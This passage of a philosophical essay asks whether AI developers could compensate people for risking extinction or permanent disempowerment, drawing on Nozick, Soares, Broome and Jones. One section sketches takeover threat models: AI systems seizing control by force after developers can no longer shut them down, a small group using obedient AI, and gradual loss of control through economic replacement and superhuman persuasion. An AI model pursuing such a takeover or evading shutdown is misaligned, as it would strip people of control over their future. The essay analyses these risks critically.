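After a single death, the victim gets nothing, but relatives may receive money from the person responsible, and a court can enforce the payment. Some payments are possible even after a genocide. In a 1952 agreement, West Germany promised 3 billion marks to Israel and 450 million to Jewish organisations, which Paul describes as the spiritual heirs of the murdered. Under a series of laws, 1.2 million people also received compensation.

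Paul finds a harder case in the Soviet Union under Lenin and Stalin, where she thinks the theory of compensation fails. Millions of victims were dead, and Stalin had killed many of the perpetrators. Nearly everyone still alive had lost relatives, property or liberty, so taxes to fund compensation would come from other victims. Paul could still say that survivors of the camps should be compensated first, but extinction would leave no survivors to compensate.

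Money paid to a widow does not compensate her husband for dying. If the dead receive nothing whether or not their heirs survive, then the lack of surviving heirs may not make extinction much harder to compensate than one death.

People who would give up their lives to help someone else are an exception. Cook and Graham cite the economist E. J. Mishan, who imagines a man so poor that his family may starve. He might agree to die in return for a payment to them, so for him some sum is enough. Extinction rules out this exception because it leaves no family, friend or cause for the money to help.

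Extinction would also destroy things that belong to nobody in particular, such as languages, music and unfinished scientific work. Kendrick asks how Keating, who gives priority to preventing bodily injury, would treat other irreparable losses, including the loss of a species. Rights theorists face a similar question, because the end of the Portuguese language would be a great loss, but it is hard to say whose rights it would infringe.

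A company could put money aside for compensation before it built a dangerous system, but this would solve the lack of a payer only if someone were left to spend the money.

### Does death harm the person who dies?

The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death harms no one, because it has not come while we exist, and we no longer exist once it has. If he was right, a sudden and painless extinction would leave nobody worse off, and a developer who caused it would owe no compensation.

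The standard reply, which the philosopher Thomas Nagel made in a 1970 essay, is that death is bad because of the good things it takes away. People can suffer harm without feeling it, for example when friends betray them and they never find out. A woman who dies at thirty loses the decades she would otherwise have enjoyed. Epicureans ask when this harm occurs, given that she doesn't exist during those decades. Many of Nagel's defenders answer that her life as a whole was worse for her than the longer one would have been, even if we cannot date the harm.

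Nozick's theory offers a simpler answer, because nearly everyone prefers to stay alive. On this theory, even someone as averse to dirty air as Howard Hughes is entitled to compensation by his own standards, so it would be odd to dismiss people's preference for staying alive because an Epicurean considers it confused. The Epicurean objection also has the implausible implication that a painless murder does not harm its victim.

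### Can anyone owe something to people who will never exist?

Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that killing everyone would be much worse than killing 99% of humanity, and that this difference is greater than the difference between killing 99% and killing nobody. His reason was that the survivors could rebuild, and civilisation might then last for an extremely long time. Other philosophers think extinction is only as bad as the deaths and suffering that cause it. On their view, if everyone freely decided not to have children, the resulting extinction would not be bad.

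Parfit's argument is hard to turn into a claim for compensation. James Fishkin, in Chapman's collection, distinguishes two views of possible people's interests. If interests are identity-specific, an act harms someone only if it makes that particular person worse off, and people who never exist are not made worse off. If interests are identity-independent, it matters how well people's lives go but not which people live them. The loss of future generations can then count as a harm, but this view gives too little weight to the separateness of persons.

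Nozick appeals to the separateness of persons when he refuses to let one person's gain cancel another's loss. His view therefore makes it hard to count the happiness of unborn generations in the case against AI. People who never exist have no rights to violate, though people born into a world that humans no longer control may have claims of their own. The rights-based argument against risking extinction must rest mainly on the eight billion people alive now. Someone who thinks the lost future matters more has a reason to oppose dangerous AI, but that reason concerns the value of outcomes rather than anyone's rights.

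### The problem of a single fatal accident

Three of the five failures apply even to a single fatal accident. No sum is enough for most people, the victim is no longer there to receive it, and nobody can measure what the life was worth to the person who lost it. If these failures make extinction uncompensable, they also make the death of one pedestrian uncompensable. Premise 1 would then forbid driving, just as it would forbid the pollution in Sobel's example.

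A defender of the argument might instead say that paying a dead pedestrian's family is good enough compensation, but that AI developers who caused extinction could not do even that. A driver may be bankrupt and a victim may have no relatives, but only extinction guarantees that there will be no heirs, no payer and no court.

This reply counts a payment to a widow as compensation to her dead husband, which Nozick's view that persons are separate rules out. A defender who wants to forbid dangerous AI but not cars still has to exempt ordinary risks or allow payment in advance.

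## Permanent disempowerment

Premise 2 covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, but disempowerment needs its own argument because most of the reasons why nobody can compensate for extinction don't apply to it. If AI systems took control of the world but left everyone alive, there would still be people to receive compensation and probably plenty of wealth to pay it with.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes survivors as permanently disempowered only if they lose the practical ability to shape important goals, challenge decisions and change the arrangements that govern AI, and have no realistic way to regain it. A country that let AI run its power grid but could go back to human operators would be dependent on AI but not permanently disempowered.

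### Three ways to lose control

AI systems might seize control by force, for instance by disabling armies and communications once developers can no longer shut the systems down.

A small group, such as a government's leaders or an AI company's executives, might instead use obedient AI systems to seize control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and those people can refuse orders. A group with automated soldiers and police would not face that risk and might hold power indefinitely.

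Humanity could also lose control gradually, without anyone seizing it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well because they depend on people. In the United States, about 60% of national output goes to workers, and consumer spending equals about 70% of output. If AI did most of the work, people would earn less and businesses would have less reason to cater to them. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose customers to faster rivals. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would need its citizens less, much as governments with large oil revenues already do. Even if each decision to hand a task to AI were sensible on its own, people might end up with no influence over these institutions.

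### Rich, healthy and powerless

In the worst version of gradual loss, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. Those people would clearly not have been fully compensated. In a milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich but lose their influence. This version is the better test of premise 2, however humanity lost control. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) suggests that keeping people rich and healthy would cost a sufficiently advanced AI a negligible amount.

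Some people would be easy to compensate in full for humanity's loss of control. A woman who sews shirts for twelve hours a day under a dictatorship has almost no political influence to lose, and she might gladly trade her present life for leisure and good medical care. In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) quotes Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak as saying that people want to be "the family pet".

Other people would not accept permanent disempowerment at any price. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies the republican theory of liberty to AI. This theory holds that people are unfree whenever someone else has arbitrary power over them. A slave whose master never interferes is still unfree, because the slave will do what the master wants in order to avoid interference. Anyone who agrees with this objects to the master's power itself, which money does not remove. People have often risked their lives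 to end foreign rule, which suggests that some of them would have refused any payment to live under it.

People may value humanity's ability to correct its mistakes even if their own part in correcting them is tiny. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity's control as a collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future. A sceptic might reply that an ordinary voter has so little of this control that losing it should be easy to compensate. A story by Nozick seems to support the sceptic. A brutal master becomes kinder, lets his slaves work in the city for part of their wages, and finally hands his power over them to a vote of all 10,000. Nozick asks at which step they stopped being slaves, to challenge the idea that a vote makes people free. If he is right, people lose little when they lose their own vote, but they may still care about losing humanity's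 collective control.

Luck argues that living under the power of a friendly AI might not be so bad. In one of Luck's examples, people corrupted by luxury decide to attack alien civilisations that might one day threaten them. An AI that could overrule people would stop the attack, and Luck thinks such an AI would be better than one that could never act against human interests. That may be true, but it doesn't show that anyone has been compensated. Luck concedes that stopping the attack is not in humanity's interests at the time, and by Nozick's standard all that matters is whether the people who lost control are worse off.

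A powerful AI could also make people easier to compensate by changing what they want. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI* expects that such a system could easily design mood-enhancing drugs, and after a few years on them even a committed democrat might be content. In a footnote, Nozick raises the general question of whether to judge the victim's position when the compensation arrives or when the crossing happens. He notes that using the later date would encourage crossings, since victims recover over time. The earlier date is better here, because otherwise a ruler could settle any claim by drugging the claimant.

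Payments could therefore fully compensate some people but not others, who would still have a claim even if most people were satisfied. A measure based on preferences does not distinguish their refusal from that of someone as fussy as Howard Hughes. But many people want a say in humanity's future, so premise 2 does not depend on a few eccentrics.

### The experience machine

A thought experiment in chapter 3 of Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* helps explain why someone might refuse such a life. Nozick imagines a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. They would think they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years they would come out briefly to choose their next two years of experiences. Nozick believes we would not plug in, because we want to do things, to be a certain sort of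 person, and to have contact with a reality that people did not construct.

He then imagines a "result machine", which would produce in the world whatever results a person would have produced. This is closer to life under a benevolent AI that cures diseases and runs governments on people's behalf. Nozick is most disturbed that these machines live our lives for us. If people value running their own lives, an AI cannot restore that control by producing better results.

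The comparison is imperfect, because people who had lost control of humanity's future could still write real novels, raise children and quarrel with their neighbours, as billions have done under emperors and dictators. They would lose their say in the largest decisions, which is a much smaller loss than spending life in a tank. Refusing the machine also shows only that we care about more than our experiences, not that nothing could compensate us for losing control of our own lives. A father who would never plug in for pleasure might do so to pay for his daughter's operation.

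Nozick also tells readers to ignore the question of who would service the machines if everyone plugged in. People who depended on payments from an all-powerful AI could not safely ignore the equivalent question.

### Who could enforce the payments?

Today, if someone stops paying compensation that a court has ordered, the court can send officers to seize their property. After a permanent seizure of control, the new rulers would decide whether courts sat and whether anyone obeyed them. Compensation would then be voluntary, and the rulers could stop it at any time. The payments would be cheap, which would give the rulers less reason to stop them, but they would also have little to fear from doing so.

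A large upfront payment would not solve the problem, because whoever controls the police can take the money back. Relying on a government to share out the wealth from AI has a similar weakness. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would give the state economic leverage over its citizens, who would no longer have much labour or tax revenue to withhold.

It may not be possible to build an AI that cannot stop the payments. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, to whom Luck is replying, doubts that anyone could build a superintelligence that was unable to act against human interests. A developer who could guarantee the payments could presumably also have guaranteed that the AI would not seize control. And if people kept some reliable way to compel payment, they would still have some power over their rulers.

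The company that built the AI could not step in either. If the AI had seized control, the company would be as powerless as everyone else. If the company's executives had, they would owe the compensation, but nobody could make them pay.

A generous ruler might compensate everyone in full without any court, and people who were happy to be pets would then have nothing to complain about. But a rule that permits an act on condition of payment is worthless if the actor can decide afterwards whether to pay. The lack of enforcement therefore supports premise 2 for more people than the refusal to accept any price does, because it also affects those who would have accepted one.

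### Losing control without any violation of rights

Gradual disempowerment is harder for a follower of Nozick to condemn, because it may not involve any boundary crossing. Suppose AI systems slowly become better than people at every job and outbid them for every resource. One participant in an online debate about AI and libertarianism argued that libertarians have no objection to this. On this view, the people have lost to better competitors, and they would be the villains if they banded together to extract payment from the winners.

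Nozick's own examples suggest much the same. The musicians in one of Arturo Toscanini's orchestras depended on his fame for their income, but Nozick denies they had any right to a say in whether he retired. He also argues that a worker who must take a bad job or starve still chooses voluntarily, as long as everyone who limited the worker's options acted within their rights. By this reasoning, a manager who must hand decisions to AI or go bankrupt also does so voluntarily. Nozick recognises people's rights over their own bodies and property, but no general right to a say in whatever affects them, and so no right to share in control of humanity's future.

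Nozick's theory does limit what people may acquire. Under a condition he adapts from Locke, nobody may take ownership of something if this leaves others worse off than if it had stayed free for all to use, unless the owner compensates them. For example, one person may not buy up all the drinkable water in the world, even if every seller agrees. The condition would also apply if AI companies bought so much land and energy that other people could not feed themselves. It would not help people who were rich but powerless. Nozick sets the baseline for being worse off so low that he expects the condition to matter only in catastrophes, and he says losing out to a competitor does not count.

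Another participant in the online debate thought that secure property rights could solve the problem. Everyone alive could receive a share of the universe now, and the law could stop AI systems from stealing it. People who cared about the long run could keep their shares, while others could sell. The critic replied that AI systems would end up owning everything by offering deals that looked attractive at first, much as loan sharks exploit people who are naive about money. The defender of property rights suggested treating such powerful persuasion as a kind of theft, like mind control, but admitted that it is hard to distinguish from the ordinary persuasion that societies allow. The critic answered that even slightly superhuman advertising would steadily shrink the human share, and that rich interests would influence the law to keep such advertising legal. By the end, the defender was claiming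 only that the scheme could work in principle.

The best option for a follower of Nozick is to treat manipulation as theft, since a sale is not truly voluntary if the seller has been deceived. But it is hard to define what counts as manipulation. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use AI assistants, suggests one standard. It holds that deferring to an AI is not disempowering in itself, but may become so if it distorts people's view of reality or leads them to value judgments that are not authentically their own. That standard would rule out many sales but allow others that the sellers later regretted, and enough of those could still leave humanity with nothing to decide.

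Premise 2 therefore holds if AI systems or a small group seize control by force. It may also hold if people lose control gradually, since people with no influence left could not enforce payments either. But premise 1 requires compensation only for crossing boundaries or risking doing so, so nobody owes compensation if people lose control through voluntary trade. If a government used AI to imprison its opponents during this gradual loss, it would violate their rights, but the AI's developer would not automatically be responsible.

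This also weakens the evidence for premise 3. The AI Impacts survey did not distinguish a violent seizure of control from a slow, peaceful loss of it, so some of the risk that researchers reported may come from outcomes that no one has a right to prevent under Nozick's theory.

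## Payment in advance to everyone put at risk

A developer might try to avoid premise 2 by paying everyone before it takes the risk, while people are alive to spend the money and courts can enforce the payment. If the payment leaves everyone no worse off, premise 2 no longer supports a ban, because the developer has compensated people for the risk itself.

Nozick thinks paying everyone put at risk in advance might be the next best course if nobody can compensate a person for death. But he expects it to be enormously cumbersome, since somebody would have to work out how much risk each act imposed on each person and then deliver the money.

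### Selling the right to a death payment

Nozick describes a cheaper arrangement with a similar effect. Under it, anyone who causes a death owes money to the victim's estate. The victim cannot use the money, but people can sell the right to it while they are alive, to a company that buys many such rights.

Suppose a factory gives each of 10,000 neighbours a separate 1 in 10,000 chance of death, and the owner must pay $5 million for each person killed. The right to that payment is worth $500 on average, so a company might offer to buy it from each neighbour for slightly less. If one neighbour dies, the company collects $5 million, which roughly covers what it paid all 10,000. Nozick admits that this does not fully compensate the neighbour who dies and that it benefits others who come to no harm, but he thinks each neighbour might still find the arrangement reasonably satisfactory beforehand.

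The sale works because the neighbours die separately, so the company that buys the right and the factory owner who owes the money both outlive the seller. In an extinction, the seller, the buyer and the AI developer would die together. The right would pay out only when nobody was left to collect, so no sensible company would pay anything for it. A developer therefore can't promise to pay for deaths and rely on a market to turn the promise into cash. It would have to pay people directly, before taking the risk.

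### Apocalypse insurance

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Nate Soares proposed that developers pay in advance everyone they put at risk, which he called "apocalypse insurance". Soares was answering the charge that libertarians cannot consistently call for AI development to stop. A libertarian may let a neighbour run a factory that spreads lead dust, provided the neighbour pays for the damage. But some people could cause more damage than they could pay for, and Soares thinks they should need insurance before they act. He describes it as "theft with extra steps" when someone keeps the winnings from a gamble and leaves other people with the losses.

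Ordinary liability insurance would not help, because an insurer would charge almost nothing to cover a developer against destroying the world, since it would never have to pay a claim. Soares would instead have the developer pay everyone it endangers in advance. The payment is meant to be a trade in which people accept the risk in exchange for money. People already let aircraft fly over their houses despite a tiny chance of a crash, and a strict libertarian could charge the airlines for that risk. When a risk is small and the profit is large, whoever imposes the risk can pay others enough that they prefer the money to their safety, and still make a profit. Soares thinks the risk from AI is so large that developers who had to pay for it in full would have to stop.

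A developer that pays people in advance is buying permission to endanger them. As one reader pointed out, this isn't insurance. If those people can refuse the offer, the scheme is a way of getting their consent. Otherwise, someone else has to set the price.

Setting a price requires a probability of disaster, and readers doubted that anyone could supply one. Probabilities understood as degrees of belief vary with what each person knows, and there are no past AI extinctions from which to calculate a frequency. Another reader feared that lawmakers with the power to choose the probability would use that power against activities that a free society should allow. Soares suggested prediction markets, in which people bet money on future events. But a bet on extinction has the same flaw as the sale of a death payment, because the winners could not collect.

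Nozick's standard makes the problem worse because it measures compensation by the victim's own preferences. The payment people will accept for a risk depends on how large they think the risk is. Someone who agrees with Yampolskiy that catastrophe is almost certain would reject a payment that would please someone who, like LeCun, thinks it very unlikely. A government could pay everyone according to an official probability, but the compensation would then be based on the government's beliefs rather than theirs.

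Some people might refuse any payment. One reader said they would accept a 16% chance of death for $1 million, but would refuse any sum for the same risk if they already had $50 million. Since the developer must compensate everyone at once, a single rich person could block the scheme, much as the man modelled on Howard Hughes could stop everyone else from driving.

Soares offers the proposal as a statement of principle and doubts that the world could organise it. It is unclear, for example, whether developers should also pay on behalf of future people, who will never exist if everyone dies. Ideally, Soares would have people refuse to trade with companies that had not paid. No such arrangement exists, so Soares treats the proposal as a reason for prohibition rather than an alternative to it, and calls for a worldwide halt to AI development. States would enforce the halt, because governments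 are "the tools we have".

### The price of a small risk

Economists' standard measure for pricing small risks of death is the value of a statistical life, which is the rate at which people trade money for such risks, scaled up to one expected death. If 1,000 people would each accept $10,000 for a 1 in 1,000 risk of dying, they would receive $10 million in total and one of them would die on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. It isn't the price at which any of them would agree to die. The economist Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* that American government agencies use figures of about $10 million or more when they assess safety policies.

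Suppose a developer wants to release a system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone. If each life is valued at $10 million, the developer would owe each person $10,000, or $82 trillion for 8.2 billion people. That is about two-thirds of the world's annual economic output of roughly $120 trillion.

An American figure is too high for most of the world. People in poor countries will usually accept less money for the same risk because money is more valuable to them, as the philosopher Broome (2022) points out in *How to value a person's life*. At $1 million per life, the developer would owe each person $1,000 and everyone together $8.2 trillion, or about 7% of world output. In *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon*, Broome (2024) objects to governments using such prices to judge how bad a loss of life is without adjusting for what money is worth to different people. The objection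 is weaker against a developer who actually pays, because full compensation only requires giving each person enough to be no worse off.

| Chance of killing everyone | Total at $10 million per life | Total at $1 million per life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $82 billion | $8.2 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $82 trillion | $8.2 trillion |
| 1 in 20 | $4,100 trillion | $410 trillion |

One of Soares's readers calculated a far smaller bill, about $100 billion a year. The reader valued the world at 20 years of its output, multiplied this by 0.38%, superforecasters' estimate of the chance of an AI apocalypse before 2100, and divided the result into 77 yearly instalments. The reader acknowledged that this leaves out the value of people's lives. At $10 million per life, a 0.38% risk would cost about $310 trillion, roughly 40 times the total of the instalments. Payments spread out until 2100 are also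 not really made in advance, because if everyone died in 2040, the remaining instalments would never be paid.

The same reader worried that even this method charges too much, because anyone with more than a 1 in 25 million chance of destroying the world would owe $1 million a year. But a 1 in 25 million chance of killing 8.2 billion people amounts to 328 expected deaths, so $1 million a year seems low.

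### Why no payment is enough for a large risk

The bottom row of the table understates the compensation needed for a 1 in 20 risk. Hammitt and Treich (2007), in *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, explain that the value of a statistical life is a good guide to compensation only for small changes in risk. As the risk grows, people become less likely to be alive to spend the money, so they demand more for each further percentage point of risk.

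Eventually no payment may be enough. Let *U*(*w*) be the utility, or overall benefit, that a person with wealth *w* gets from being alive, and set the utility of death at 0. Suppose also that no amount of wealth could raise the person's utility above some maximum, *U*<sub>max</sub>. A payment *x* makes up for a risk of death *p* only if

(1 − *p*) × *U*(*w* + *x*) ≥ *U*(*w*).

The left side is the chance of surviving multiplied by the utility of surviving with the extra money. Since *U*(*w* + *x*) cannot exceed *U*<sub>max</sub>, no payment can satisfy the condition if *p* is greater than 1 − *U*(*w*)/*U*<sub>max</sub>. For someone whose life is already 90% as good as money could make it, this limit is 10%. That person would rationally refuse an 11% risk of death even for all the wealth in the world.

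The shape of the utility curve determines how quickly the price rises. One curve in Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, can be written as *U* = 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is a person's consumption as a multiple of the American average of about $40,000 a year. The average American then has a utility of 6 out of a possible 7, so the limit is one in seven, or about 14.3%. The curve implies the following prices for a single, immediate risk of death:

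| Risk of death | Extra consumption needed every year afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1% | $2,600 |
| 5% | $18,500 |
| 10% | $80,000 |
| 14% | $1.7 million |
| 15% | No amount is enough |

The highest risk that money can compensate for is lower for rich people because they gain less from extra money. On the same curve, no payment could compensate someone who spends $400,000 a year for a risk above 1.4%. That is well below the 5% median in the AI Impacts survey, although the survey question also covered disempowerment. The curve is much less believable for poor people, since it implies that anyone living on less than about $5,700 a year would be better off dead.

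A critic could deny that utility has a maximum. If each doubling of consumption always adds the same amount of utility, some payment would make up for any risk short of certain death. Jones considers this possibility and finds its implications unappealing, because anyone who accepted it should be willing to accept a 99% chance of human extinction for a large enough prize. It is much more plausible that the risk a payment can make up for has a limit below 100%, though nobody knows exactly where that limit lies, and it will differ from person to person.

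### Prices that depend on ignorance

Broome (1978), in *Trying to Value a Life*, argues that prices for small risks are illegitimate too, because people accept them only out of ignorance. Suppose a government knows that a project will kill someone but doesn't know whom. If it asked the victim to name a price, no finite sum would be enough. E. J. Mishan had avoided this result by asking everyone to price a small risk instead. Each person then asks for a modest sum, so the total is finite and the project may go ahead.

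Broome tests Mishan's method with a series of examples. In one, a computer has put the names of those who will die in a sealed box. Officials would have to reject the project if they opened the box, so they leave it shut and approve the project. In another, the government knows who will die but has not told them, so they ask for very little compensation. Under Mishan's method, officials would also choose a project that kills a thousand unknown people over one that kills a single known person. And if people ignore risks as small as one in ten million, a country of fifty million could kill five of its citizens at random and count their deaths as costing nothing.

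Broome concludes that the correct price is the one people would give once the project's effects are settled, because compensation is supposed to ensure that nobody loses, and after the project somebody has lost. He doesn't infer that every project that kills someone is wrong. Money may be a poor measure of large losses, just as roses would be a poor measure of losses that money can compensate for, and a project that harms some people might still do enough good to be worthwhile. Followers of Nozick cannot argue this way, because they don't accept benefits to others as a substitute for compensation.

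Linnerooth (1982), in *Murdering Statistical Lives . . . ?*, agrees with Broome that money can be a thoroughly misleading measure, since it is worthless to someone who is dying. But she defends pricing deaths in advance when the risks are small. Hammitt and Treich trace what they call "Broome's paradox" to how the price of a risk rises with its size. Suppose two people have $100,000 each, value every dollar equally, and have no use for money after death. One of them will die, but neither knows which, so each faces a 50% risk and would accept $100,000 for it. Once they learn who will die, the victim's price becomes infinite and the survivor's falls to zero. Learning this changes neither the expected number of deaths nor the total expected utility. On this account, treating a sum of money as a sum of wellbeing is a mistake, and it is most misleading when someone's risk is high.

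By 2022 Broome was also arguing that the badness of a risk is proportional to its probability, while the money needed to compensate for it rises faster than the probability and may become infinite. He and his critics therefore disagree less than it first appears. None of them thinks that money can make up for every large risk of death, and a several percent risk of extinction is large by the standards of cost–benefit analysis, which usually deals with risks like 1 in 10,000.

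Extinction also differs from most of Broome's examples, in which some people are certain to die and the only uncertainty is who. With a dangerous AI system, people know that everyone would die in a catastrophe, but they don't know whether one will happen. If the system turned out to be harmless, everyone could keep the money and nobody would have lost anything. In this respect, payment in advance suits a small risk of extinction better than it suits Sobel's pollution, which will probably kill someone.

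The sealed box example still applies because further research could remove some of the uncertainty about an AI system. A company might suspect that a month of testing would reveal a serious danger. If it paid everyone before testing, or hid worrying results, it would get a low price by keeping people ignorant. For the price to be fair, the developer would at least have to run the available tests and publish the results.

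Advance payment could be defended on the grounds that losing a gamble does not make the original price unfair to someone who accepted it. Nozick gives the example of workers who earn higher wages in risky jobs. Those workers agreed to the risk, so this defence does not cover a person who is sent a cheque and exposed to a 1% chance of death without being asked.

### Shares in AI's future benefits

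Even if a price exists, developers could not pay it out of what they own now. Moving existing wealth around cannot make everyone richer, because it makes some people poorer. The compensation would have to come mostly from new wealth, and the obvious source is the AI itself. Soares accepts that a company could make some of its payments in shares of the value its technology later creates.

A promise of this kind pays only if people survive, but cash is also useless to people who don't survive. One reader nevertheless called it a loophole that made the plan almost worthless. Suppose OpenAI announced that after creating superintelligence it would keep 10% of the universe and give humanity the other 90%. If asked to pay, it could offer humanity 91% instead. One percent of the universe is worth far more than $100 billion, so OpenAI would nominally have paid what it owed while endangering people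 exactly as before. The same reader also saw a problem with refusing such promises, since the world might then forbid a project with a 0.38% chance of destroying everyone and a 99% chance of creating a perfect society.

Soares had already raised two doubts about these promises. The company doesn't own the stars, so offering people a share of them may amount to compensating people with what is already theirs. And a company should perhaps get credit only for benefits that would not exist without it. If a more careful rival would deliver the same cures five years later, the first company is offering only five years' earlier access, which is worth much less than the cures themselves.

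People might also be unable to collect from a company that had built a superintelligence or lost control of one. A developer could reduce this problem by transferring shares to everyone before starting work, but the shares would be valuable only as long as someone enforced shareholders' rights.

### How much risk could the benefits make up for?

Jones's *A.I. Dilemma* (later journal version, 2024) helps show how much the benefits could be worth. Jones asks when a planner who adds up everyone's utility should use a powerful AI that might kill everyone. Nobody in the model receives compensation, and Nozick rejects adding up utility across people in this way. But Jones also assumes that everyone is alike and shares equally in the benefits, so a gamble worth taking for the planner is worth taking for each person. We can therefore also use the model to work out when AI's benefits would fully compensate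 people in advance.

In the simpler of Jones's two models, each year of AI use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. If utility rises by the same amount with each doubling of consumption, the planner should use the AI for 40 years. Consumption would grow 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction would reach about one in three. With the utility curve that gave the average American a limit of one in seven, the planner should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk is 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, the planner should not use the AI at all under either assumption about utility.

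In the other model, the only extinction risk comes at the moment people adopt the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately. AI might also halve the death rate, raising life expectancy to 200 years. The table shows the largest risk worth taking in each case. γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and it is 2 for the one-in-seven curve.

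| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth would not make up for a risk much above 7%. When γ is 2, the cutoff is half the earlier limit of one in seven because people would have grown richer even without AI. Many of the estimates behind premise 3 are around this level or higher, so wealth alone would probably not be enough to compensate people for the risk.

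Longer lives are a more promising form of compensation than money. Someone who is already wealthy gains little from more wealth but could gain a lot from another century of life, so the maximum that applies to wealth does not apply in the same way to years of life. If AI doubled life expectancy, its benefits could make up for a risk of more than one in four. This is the best case for compensation in advance, because a developer could compensate people even for a risk that no amount of money could cover.

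However, the developer would have to compensate everyone, and people differ in how much risk they would accept. Jones points out that poor people would be more willing to gamble for higher living standards than rich or cautious people. Age and health must matter too. A woman of 80 with cancer might accept a 10% risk for a good chance of a cure, while her healthy granddaughter would rather wait. Even if the gamble is worth taking on average, that does not compensate the granddaughter.

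The model also compares using AI with never using it. Jones acknowledges that it may be better to delay until the risk is as low as it can get. If people could still get most of the extra years after waiting a decade, those years are a poor reason to accept a 25% risk of extinction now.

Jones gets even more extreme results by giving more weight to the future. With γ at 2 or 3, a planner might accept a risk of up to about 91% to halve the death rate. This result depends partly on population growth, because the model keeps the birth rate constant, so longer lives mean many more people. The happiness of these additional people, which a utilitarian can count, does nothing to compensate someone alive today for a 91% chance of being killed.

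### Paying to reduce the risk

Jones's 2025 paper assumes that companies will develop advanced AI and estimates how much a society should spend to make it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, an average American should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than the country's annual output per person, about $85,000. In the main example, extinction has a 1% chance of happening after ten years, and spending could remove at most half of that risk. Spending a year's output would remove half of the removable part. Even if future generations count for nothing, the best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output each year for the decade, which would lower the risk to 0.67%.

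These inputs are guesses, so Jones ran the model 10 million times with different values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. It was zero in a third of the runs, generally because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. This wide spread is a reason to distrust any single figure, but for most of the values Jones tried, people would gain more from having the money spent on reducing the risk than from keeping it.

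A duty to pay in advance would give developers a strong reason to reduce the risk. At $10 million per life, a developer that cut the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million would cut its bill from $82 trillion to $82 billion, which the largest technology companies could raise. Each person would receive $10, which might be less than the cost of delivering it. People who drive to work already impose risks of that size on others without paying them in advance.

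## Ordinary risks of death and the line between tolerable and intolerable risk

Driving, flying and mining kill people whom no payment can compensate, yet hardly anyone wants to ban them. If the argument against frontier AI also rules out these activities, it is too broad. Premise 4 is meant to prevent this, but it requires a way to distinguish ordinary risks from the risk from AI.

In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Nicholas Decker argues against people who oppose AI on grounds of duty or rights. He says that building artificial general intelligence only raises the possibility that people will die, as do driving to work and talking to someone while carrying the flu. A person who plays outside might even catch a disease that goes on to wipe out humanity. If risking other people's deaths is not always wrong, opponents of AI have to say how much risk is too much. Decker thinks they then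 lose the argument, because "once you start arguing about which numbers to believe in you've acceded to consequentialism", the view that only outcomes matter.

Decker also thinks extinction is not special, because everyone now alive will die anyway. A follower of Nozick can easily answer this, since shooting a ninety-year-old man violates his rights even if he had only a month to live. The comparison with driving is harder to answer.

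### Nozick's search for a line

Nozick himself notes that mines and trains may endanger passers-by as much as a game of Russian roulette that someone forces them to play, if the revolver has enough chambers. A society might allow mines and trains but forbid the roulette because only mines and trains are valuable. But someone has to decide which activities are valuable enough, and without a government, nobody is entitled to decide this for everyone. Judging activities by their value to society also comes close to the adding up of benefits that Nozick rejects.

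He then considers a numerical threshold. Multiply the probability of a harm, *p*, by its size, *H*. The act violates the person's rights if

*p* × *H* ≥ *V*,

where *V* is the same for every act. The difficulty is choosing *V*. One option is the smallest harm that violates someone's rights when it is certain to happen. But in the natural-rights tradition, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so *V* could be no more than the harm of losing a penny. If we value one expected death at $10 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone already has an expected harm of one cent. An ordinary drive past someone's house could easily exceed that. Setting *V* at $100 would make more driving permissible, but the theory would then have to explain why a certain theft of $50 is still a violation.

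Nozick finds it "difficult to imagine a principled way" for his tradition to draw the line. In a footnote he suggests that it may be a mistake to look for the line on the scale of probability, because any point between 0 and 1 will seem arbitrary. A better theory might sort risky acts by some other feature, and might even forbid one act while permitting another with a greater expected harm. He says he knows of no satisfactory theory of this kind.

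### A right against every risk

McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, does not rely on a line between tolerable and intolerable risk. McCarthy holds that people have a right against every risk of harm that others impose on them, however small, but that other considerations can override this right. Suppose a woman will die without a drug, and the only supply within reach belongs to a neighbour who is on holiday. She may take what she needs, though she infringes the neighbour's right and owes compensation afterwards.

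The greater the burden an infringement places on the right-holder, the more good it must do to be justified. For a risk, McCarthy measures the burden by multiplying the harm by its probability. A little pleasure is enough to justify a Sunday drive that gives a man beside the road a one-in-a-million chance of death. Speeding needs a much better reason, such as a critically injured passenger. Exposing someone to high levels of radiation is normally wrong however much good it does.

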